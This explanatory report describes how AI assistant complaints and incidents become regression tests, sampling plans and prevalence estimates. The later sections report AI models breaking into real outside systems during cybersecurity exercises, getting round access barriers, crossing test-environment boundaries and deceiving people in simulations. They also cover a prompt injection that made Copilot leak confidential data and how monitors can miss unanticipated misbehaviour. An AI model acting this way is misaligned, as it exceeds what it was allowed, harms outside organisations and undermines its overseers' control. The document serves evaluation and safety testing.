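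| Logs from filters and other components | whether a filter removed a sentence about the deadline |
| Exact version, settings and change history | whether a recent update caused the fault, and how to run the same system again |

The passenger can supply only the first of these, and only if she kept a copy. Jake Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's advice.

Without the other records, even a well-publicised failure can remain unexplained. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak. But Ezell's team could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had treated the hidden commands as its user's instructions or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. This difference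 affects whether the fix is likely to stop a differently worded attack.

Companies may also delete the records before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers an agreement to store nothing. If the airline had a 30-day limit and refused a claim six weeks after the conversation, the log would be gone by the time the passenger had a reason to complain. Keeping everything for years would create a privacy problem, because people tell assistants about illnesses, debts and deaths. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting only edited logs in the report and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. They would store logs for longer where mistakes are more harmful, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

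### What the law requires companies to report

New laws oblige some companies to report incidents, but hardly any of these duties reach ordinary assistant failures.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In 2025, the European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The main high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

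The postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

A separate duty in Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a wrong refund deadline would not count.

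California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The definition is narrow and would almost certainly not have covered the GPT-4o update. It includes the theft of a model and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

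Members of the public may report too, but the California Legislature requires the form to cover only the date, a short plain statement of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Reports need not include logs. CalMatters (2025) found that outsiders can't obtain the reports through public records requests, and companies may black out what they regard as trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

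New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It has a 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and requires the same four items as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What the public databases count

Company records and legal reports are mostly closed, so outsiders depend on databases that draw largely on the news. The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* by its editor, Atherton (2026). The OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry describes another independent collection, which began in 2019 and also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. The largest is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, with about 19,533 entries in early December 2026.

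The OECD's total is so much higher partly because software finds and classifies the entries and because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Entries dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Another entry combines a British test on a simulated network with a cyberattack on the Canadian government and labels the pair as an incident that caused harm. The Canadian attack also seems to have its own entry. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that such duplicates are likely when news arrives more than four days after an event.

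Most entries in these databases have little to do with how an assistant answers its users. Jeff Stanley and Hannah Lettie of the research organisation MITRE searched the AI Incident Database for "chatbot" or "LLM" in June 2024 and found 135 incidents. Only 52 were conversations in which the system's output caused or could have caused harm (*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, 2024).

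Those 52 still showed what forms failures can take. Stanley and Lettie sorted them into ten kinds, including false information, commitments the company never meant to make, and emotional dependence. A company planning a chatbot could use the list to find failures it had forgotten to test for. Knowing about a failure doesn't prevent it, though. A New York City official cited the Air Canada case as the sort of incident a government service could not accept, but the city's own chatbot later gave answers that conflicted with city policy.

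The counts are much harder to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Over a similar period, more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it, which could also have raised the count. The OECD observes that incidents seem to have attracted more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more coverage of other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices, would also lower it.

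The number of incidents recorded also depends on what the editors choose to look for. From February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents, and in the next three months it added 148. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press, and he warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The earlier batch also included incidents found through targeted searches of Balkan news. The later batch includes a failure of Google's earthquake alerts from February 2023, so the year an incident enters the database can differ from the year it happened.

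The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, risk and severity. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents that the Initiative attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while systems that generate images, video or voices came to account for about half of all reports. The number of errors by assistants may still have risen, because their share also falls when other kinds of incident increase faster. For example, if a database records 40 errors among 100 incidents one year and 60 among 300 the next, because deepfake scams have multiplied, the share of errors halves while their number rises by half.

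The labels are also less reliable than they look in a chart. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes, but only after the researchers had improved its instructions using the same ten incidents. When experts disagree this much about severity, a model can agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still leave severity quite uncertain.

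One well-documented report can prove that an assistant gave a harmful answer, and several similar ones can suggest what to test next. A count of reports can't give a failure rate without the number of comparable conversations and the share of failures that went unreported. A rise in the count is reliable evidence of a trend only if use, reporting habits and the editors' methods stayed the same, and all three have been changing.

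## How does a complaint or incident become a test?

A complaint describes one conversation with one version of an assistant. To find out whether the assistant still makes the mistake, an auditor has to turn the complaint into a test case that others can rerun and grade the same way. Suppose the invented airline has 900 complaints about its assistant, including one from the passenger who followed the assistant's advice to fly first and claim later.

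### From 900 complaints to 60 cases

The airline first removes duplicates, because one passenger may complain about the same conversation by email, by phone and to a regulator. An auditor who uses public incidents has to do the same. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. They involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The AI Incident Database files all three as one incident with 16 press reports, so writing a test case for each report would produce 16 copies of one case. But complaints from 20 passengers who got the same wrong deadline in separate conversations are not duplicates, and their number is worth recording.

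Staff then label each complaint by type, such as a misstated policy or a failed booking search, and by severity, such as how much money the passenger lost. Two people should label each complaint independently, since even the experts who rated incidents for the MIT tracker often disagreed about severity.

An incident's label may have to change after an investigation. Anthropic at first described its July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A test based on the first label would have checked the exercise's network settings but not the models' behaviour.

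After removing duplicates, the airline has 600 complaints, 12 of them severe. Its staff have time to reconstruct only 60, and what the airline can conclude depends on how it chooses them.

| Sampling method | How the airline chooses | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every complaint has the same chance of selection | What share of the 600 the current assistant still gets wrong, within a margin of error |
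| Stratified | It divides the complaints into groups, such as severe and other, and samples each group at random | The same for each group, and for all 600 after weighting |
| By judgement | It picks complaints that look serious or instructive | Whether those particular failures still happen, but no percentage for the 600 |

Suppose an airline has a file of 600 complaints, 12 of them severe. A random sample of 60 has a 28% chance of containing no severe complaints. The airline can avoid this by taking all 12 and a random 48 of the other 588. If the current assistant still gets 9 of the severe cases and 12 of the others wrong, it fails 21 of 60, or 35%. That rate is too high for the whole file, because severe cases make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of the file. Scaling the 12 failures in 48 up to all 588 gives 147, so the estimate for the file is 9 + 147 = 156 failures in 600, or 26%.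 This estimate covers only failures that passengers noticed and reported.

### Restoring the original conditions

To rerun a conversation, the auditor needs the same records as someone investigating what went wrong in it, including the assistant's exact version and settings. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the conversation, and archived copies of relevant web pages. For the passenger's complaint, the airline would need its refund page from that day, a fictitious booking that matches hers, and every message before the wrong answer.

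The airline should run the case on both the old and current versions of the assistant. If only the old version fails, something has probably improved. If neither fails, the reconstruction may lack whatever caused the original failure, so the current version's success is little evidence of improvement. If the old version no longer exists and the current one passes, the airline can't tell whether the assistant improved or the reconstruction left out the cause.

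### Consent and personal data

A complaint about a bereavement refund may contain names, travel dates, a booking reference and a death certificate. A passenger who sends these to get her money back has not thereby agreed to let contractors read them in a test set for years. The airline can ask on its complaint form whether it may use the conversation for testing, and tell her how to withdraw permission later. If she refuses, its staff can write a fictional case about the same kind of mistake. The legal limits on using her complaint without consent depend on the country and on the terms she accepted.

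Even with consent, the airline should remove personal details that the test doesn't need and replace the ones it does need with consistent substitutes. If the passenger wrote two days after her flight, the invented dates must also be two days apart. Changing "grandmother" to "friend" would change the right answer, and leaving it blank would make the question unanswerable.

Removing personal details can also distort the grading. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that the removal process caused some false alarms and that it might affect the two models differently. A false alarm could occur if, for example, a model repeats a detail deleted from the user's message, because the grader would see no source for it.

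### How many runs does it take?

A failure that happened once may not reappear when the auditor first tries to reproduce it. If it occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is 0.98^n. The auditor therefore needs 149 runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it. With ten runs, the chance of not seeing it is 82%.

| Failure rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
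|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Running all 60 cases 149 times each would take 8,940 conversations. The airline could instead run each case ten times, which gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure if the assistant fails that case 30% of the time. It could keep the 149 runs for severe complaints that haven't recurred.

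The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If the assistant used to fail in 2% of runs, ten good runs are almost no evidence that the repair worked, because an unchanged assistant would produce them 82% of the time. After 149 runs without a failure, the airline can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero.

### Stripping the case and writing variants

Once the failure recurs, the auditor removes one detail at a time and reruns the case to see which ones affect the failure rate. Suppose the original conversation includes a question about seats and a claim that staff have approved the refund. The assistant fails 40 of 100 runs with both included, 43 of 100 without the seat question, and 5 of 100 without the claim about staff. The auditor can drop the seat question but has to keep the claim about staff, since a difference of less than about 14 points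 could easily be chance with this many runs.

A short case is easier to understand and to try on another assistant, and it reveals less about the passenger. The auditor should still keep a full-length version, because some failures develop only over a long conversation.

The auditor then writes variants of the case that change the wording, the order of the facts or details that shouldn't affect the answer. A group of related cases gives a steadier measure than one case, since a single failure may be bad luck. *CASPER* (2026) applies this idea to language-model software by automatically finding "slices", groups of cases with similar meaning on which a model does uniformly well or badly. An average over the whole test set could hide a slice on which the model has become worse.

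Every variant needs an expected behaviour, which a person should take from the company's policy. If a model writes the expected answer from what the assistant currently does, the error can become the standard. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this risk in ordinary software. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had language models write tests for the faulty code, with nobody checking the results. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, a test treated the faulty behaviour as correct. This happened more often than the tests revealed a fault. If the airline's test were written this way, it would pass the assistant for giving the wrong refund deadline and fail it once somebody corrected the deadline.

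The airline adds the finished cases to its regression tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set that includes previously observed failures and runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the document search or a large part of the documents changes. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, as long as they contain no new factual errors, leaks of sensitive data or other breaches. If the airline changes its refund policy, someone also has to update the expected behaviour, or the tests will still check for the old deadline.

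### Moffatt v. Air Canada as a set of tests

The decision in Jake Moffatt's case contains enough facts to build a small test set. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt flew to Toronto the next day, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and flew home on the 18th.

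In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That would have been the time to write a regression test, though the decision does not record what the airline changed or whether it tested the change.

An outside auditor can't reproduce the original failure because the decision quotes only part of the chatbot's reply and not Moffatt's question, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. The auditor can still write a plausible question and test whether a current assistant makes the same mistake.

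The decision also helps define what counts as a pass. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. An answer that gives the wrong rule should therefore fail even if it links to the right page.

The cases below use the airline's policy as the decision describes it. An auditor testing a current assistant would first have to check the airline's present rules.

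| Case | Passenger's situation | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A grandmother died today. The passenger flies tomorrow and asks how to get the bereavement fare. | Explains that the airline won't consider a request after travel is complete |
| Near variant | The passenger flew last week on a ticket issued 30 days ago and wants the refund form. | Explains that it is too late, although 90 days have not passed |
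| Near variant | The passenger asks whether the paperwork can wait until after the trip. | Answers no and explains what to do before leaving |
| Near variant | A friend has told the passenger that everyone has 90 days to claim. | Corrects the friend's claim |
| Control | The passenger's mother died this morning. The passenger hasn't booked and asks whether the airline offers a reduced fare. | Answers yes and explains how to request it |
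| Wider class | The passenger asks about another policy, such as baggage, pets or name changes. | States no rule that the linked page contradicts |

A further variant using Moffatt's own dates would be harder to grade. Moffatt held two one-way tickets and applied after the first flight but before the second. The part of the policy quoted in the decision doesn't make clear whether the travel was complete at that point, at least for the return ticket, so the auditor would need a ruling from the airline before adding this case.

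The control catches an assistant that tells everyone no discount is available, which would cost grieving passengers a fare that the airline does offer.

The auditor tests for the wider class of error by listing the airline's policy pages and writing a question about each page, with an answer that depends on a deadline or an exception. With 40 pages and five runs per question, this takes 200 conversations. A model can compare the statements in each answer with the linked page, and a person can check the contradictions it finds. This test would detect errors like the one in Moffatt's case across all the airline's policy pages, but not mistakes on the pages themselves.

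### Errors that ChatGPT users flagged

OpenAI runs a much larger test based on user reports. It collects ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, removes identifying details and measures how often a new model makes errors in the same conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because they seem especially likely to produce errors, so the results don't show how often the model makes errors in ordinary use.

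In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. The figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, and a response with even one wrong claim counts as containing an error.

As a made-up example, suppose the older model makes five claims per response, each with a 70% chance of being correct, and that errors are independent. It gets all five right 17% of the time, so 83% of its responses contain an error. The newer model makes 11 claims, each with an 86% chance of being correct. Its claims are 23% more likely to be right, but it gets all 11 right only 19% of the time, so 81% of its responses still contain an error. Both models average about 1.5 wrong claims per response.

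The improvement in individual claims helps a user who wants a single fact much more than someone who copies the whole response into a report, who also has more claims to check. A company that published only the 23% figure would overstate the newer model's reliability for people who use whole responses.

By September, OpenAI was measuring both whether a response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the specific error a user had flagged. A model may correct a flagged date but still get a name wrong. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at settings where the models spend little time reasoning.

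### Four incidents with Claude models

The fullest published example of turning incidents into tests is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each began as a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

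Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that group. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

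#### Replaying the transcripts

Anthropic cut off three of the transcripts just before a harmful action and had nine models write the next step. The table shows roughly how often the model involved in each incident and two newer models avoided the harmful action.

| Transcript | Model in the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
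| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

An auditor with only the Mythos 5 transcript might have concluded that Opus 5 no longer had the problem. The research model's transcript would have suggested that it still did.

Replay is quick and gives every model the same situation, but it doesn't show how a model would have got there itself. Each model had to continue from another model's actions, and Anthropic sampled only one step at these points. A model that would never have begun such a course of action may continue it when the transcript makes the earlier actions look like its own.

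Replay also showed that a single recorded outcome can be misleading. The research model originally stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original good decision may have been luck.

Anthropic then edited the transcripts to see which details mattered, much as the airline's auditor removes details from a complaint. Opus 4.7 acted against the real target in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the target was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate, which was about 67%. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A useful test for this model therefore has to vary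 the information it gets about permission.

Other edits showed why a simplified case can miss a failure. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident alone, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. A test that showed the model one result at a time would have suggested that it could recognise a real system.

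#### Rebuilding the situation

To see what models would do from the beginning, Anthropic simulated the situation using an internal version of Petri, the automated auditor. The model was given a simulated internet and an exercise it could solve only by going outside its permitted limits. Anthropic counted a run as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside organisation's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 failed 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not their improvement over Mythos 5.

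Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these percentages. The automated auditor tries to provoke harmful behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so the results can't predict how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The simulation may also be less realistic than the incidents. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake. If clumsy messages revealed that it was a simulation, the harmful actions are less worrying than they look. The actions may instead reflect the same biased reasoning as in the real incidents, and Anthropic could not rule out either explanation. It also warns against using the results to rank models finely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

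Anthropic also tested the wider class of behaviour with ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without trying to get past the boundary of its test environment. The table compares these results with those from the rebuilt incident.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the rebuilt incident | Attempt to cross the boundary in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
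| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different actions, so only the models' rankings can be compared, and they differ a lot between the columns. Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt incident but was the worst model in the other tasks. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in those tasks but acted harmfully in a third of the rebuilt incidents. Anthropic has made both scenarios a standard part of its testing before release.

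A third simulation copied parts of an incident in which OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack. This could mean that the models were safe or that the test could not provoke the failure. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat, which attacked in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least some models that would attack.

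### When a repair fixes only the reported case

This procedure most often misleads a company when engineers fix the reported case but not the broader class of error. Suppose the airline adds "Never offer a bereavement refund after travel" to its assistant's instructions. The assistant now passes the original case, but the new instruction doesn't stop it from giving a passenger the wrong baggage deadline.

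Ordinary software has the same problem. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) studied language models that repair faults in programs. In about 24% of the unsuccessful repairs it analysed, the new code passed every available test but was still wrong. One repair fixed part of the fault but deleted a block of code that ran only when a certain file existed. No test covered that situation, so the repair looked correct.

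To test whether a repair works beyond the examples the engineers were given, the auditor writes, say, 30 variants of a complaint and randomly assigns 15 to the engineers and 15 to a hidden set. Random assignment makes the two sets about equally hard on average, and the auditor checks this by running both before the repair. If the failure rate falls on the visible variants after the repair but stays high on the hidden ones, the engineers have fitted the repair to the examples they saw.

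The invented failure rates below show how different repairs would appear in such a test.

| Test cases | Before any repair | One sentence added | Assistant declines all bereavement questions | Assistant checks its answer against the linked page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 60% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Visible variants | 55% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Hidden variants | 55% | 35% | 0% | 4% |
| Controls where the answer is yes | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
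| Questions about other policies | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Testing only the original case would favour the two worst repairs. Hidden variants of that case show that the added sentence doesn't work more generally, and the controls catch the assistant that declines everything. Only the questions about other policies show which repair also fixes the wider class of error.

Running each of the 15 hidden variants 20 times gives 300 results but covers only 15 ways of asking. More runs make the results for those 15 more precise, but testing other wordings requires more variants. Hidden cases lose their value if engineers keep adjusting the assistant until the hidden score improves, even if they never read the cases, so the auditor should replace some of the cases after every few repairs.

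OpenAI ran an unfamiliar test of this kind after the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer outside the assigned target, where a model should not go. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted locations in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training exercises to match this test, although its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

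In another OpenAI test, Astra did not respect every limit. Models doing simulated office work ran into barriers they should have respected, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. These situations were mostly low-stakes, but they involved the same general failure to respect a restriction as the incident. OpenAI would have missed this failure by testing only the situation from the incident.

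## How often do these failures happen in ordinary use?

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 failed about 18% of the harassment cases in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. In the same report, OpenAI estimated that its grader would mark about 0.056% of the model's responses in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 1,800, as potential breaches of the harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, but both can be right because the benchmark uses conversations chosen for their difficulty, while the estimate covers all responses, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

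The 0.056% figure is a forecast that OpenAI made before release by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the finished product, which has further safeguards. OpenAI also called the method experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

The figure also counts responses, not conversations. If every response carried the same independent risk, a conversation with 20 responses would have a 1.1% chance of containing at least one flagged response. Failures probably cluster in a small number of conversations, so the share of conversations affected is likely lower.

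### Hard cases in a million conversations

The invented airline can show how a failure rate on hard cases, a prevalence and complaints are related. Suppose its assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a year and 1% of them are hard cases, for example because a booking has two matching records or the passenger insists that staff have approved a refund.

| | Hard conversations | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
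| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 20% | 0.1% | 0.299% |
| Failures | 2,000 | 990 | 2,990 |
| Share of failures that passengers report | 5% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Complaints | 100 | about 10 | about 110 |

A challenge set of typical hard conversations would give a failure rate of 20%, which is 67 times the prevalence of 0.299%. Complaints would understate the prevalence, because the airline receives only one for every 9,100 conversations.

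The complaints also overstate the share of failures that happen in hard conversations. These conversations account for 67% of the failures but 91% of the complaints, because passengers are more likely to report a failure in a hard conversation than in an ordinary one. An airline that divided its effort in proportion to complaints would put about a tenth of it into ordinary conversations, where a third of the failures happen.

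Prevalence depends on the passengers as well as the assistant. If a week of storms raised the share of hard conversations from 1% to 5%, prevalence would rise to about 1.1% even if the assistant did not change. A prevalence figure therefore needs a date and a description of the traffic it covers.

### Weighting a sample

The airline doesn't know the failure rates in the table, so it has to estimate them by reading a sample of conversations. If its staff can read 1,000, the simplest method is to draw them at random and count the failures. They would find three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none.

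A stratified sample finds more. The airline draws 500 hard conversations and 500 others at random, then weights the results as it did for its file of complaints:

estimated prevalence = (N₁ ÷ N) × p₁ + (N₂ ÷ N) × p₂

Here N is the number of all conversations, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hard and other conversations, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two samples. If the sample rates match the true rates, the estimate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%. Without the weights, the airline would count about 100 failures in 1,000 conversations and report 10%, about 34 times the true rate.

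The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sampling.

| 1,000 conversations | Expected failures found | Standard error of the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 3 | 0.17 percentage points |
| 500 hard and 500 others | about 100 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 113 hard and 887 others | about 24 | 0.11 percentage points |

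Drawing 500 conversations from each group improves the estimate only a little, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary conversations. Each ordinary conversation in the sample represents 1,980 real ones, so a single failure among them adds about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The most precise split draws most of the sample from the ordinary group but gives engineers far fewer failures to study. None of the three samples is precise enough to detect a modest improvement in the assistant. The airline would have to read about 33,000 randomly drawn conversations to get a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, a tenth of the prevalence.

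The airline also has to sort all million conversations into the two groups before it draws the sample. Even a poor keyword search can do this. Any hard conversations it misses end up in the other group, where they still have a known chance of selection, so the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise.

Complaints and most challenge sets can't be weighted this way because nobody knows each case's chance of selection. The 100 complaints about hard conversations could come from 2,000 failures if passengers reported 5% of them, or from 500 if they reported 20%. The complaints would look the same either way, but prevalence would be 0.299% in the first case and 0.149% in the second. The airline could find out the reporting rate by checking a random sample of conversations for failures and seeing which failures led to complaints, but that sample would already give it the prevalence.

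Passengers don't complain about failures they never notice, so the complaint file omits those failures, and weighting the other complaints can't correct for this. Red-teamers, by contrast, may invent cases that don't match any real conversation.

### When the sample contains no failures

A sample without failures still sets an upper limit on how common they are. If *n* randomly drawn conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for repeated runs of one case. For 1,000 conversations, the limit is 0.3%. That is about the true rate in the example, so a sample of this size could contain no failures even if there were 3,000 a year.

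OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Its monitoring model flagged none of the responses at the highest severity level, which covers harmful actions that form part of a broader plan. If the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about one flag in 18,000 tasks. The limit on harmful actions themselves is higher if the monitor misses some of them. If it would catch only half, for example, that limit is about one in 9,000.

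An auditor may dismiss a single strange response, so finding a new kind of failure takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that there were at most ten such kinds and that their procedure would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. The simple rule would have given a limit almost seven times lower.

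### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the airline's staff have graded every conversation correctly. In practice, a model does most of the grading when samples are large, and it misses some real failures and flags some good responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good responses that it does not flag.

A grader that works well on a challenge set can be misleading on ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer. Applied to all the airline's conversations, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 2,691 of the 2,990 failures, but also 9,970 (1%) of the 997,010 good conversations. Only 21% of its flags would be real failures, and the apparent failure rate would be 1.27%, more than four times the true rate. On a challenge set where the assistant fails in 20% of cases, 96% of the same grader's flags would be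 real failures.

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct the result with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the airline, the formula gives (0.0127 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.3%. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the grader's specificity were really 99.3% and the airline assumed 99%, the formula would return a negative failure rate.

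Having people check a random sample of the flags is safer. If they read 500 and confirm 106, then about 21% of the flags are real, and 21% of the 1.27% flag rate is 0.27%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.3% again, without using the specificity. The airline still has to measure sensitivity by running the grader on known failures.

The result depends on which failures the airline uses. OpenAI tested the monitor that it used on staff coding sessions with GPT-5.5. The monitor gave a rating of serious 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI's staff had labelled as serious misbehaviour, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. To imitate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases but rated fewer than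 half of them as serious. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated as serious, so they would have missed many of the unanticipated ones.

Both corrections also assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate whatever it is grading. GPT-5.5's April hate score, in which the grader wrongly failed translations, shows how this assumption can fail. GPT-5.5's recorded failure rate on the challenge set was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If GPT-5.5's real failure rate was also 5.7%, more than half of its recorded failures were false. A specificity measured on GPT-5.4's responses would not have corrected this, because the errors came from translation requests, which the two models may have handled differently.

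### How OpenAI forecasts failure rates

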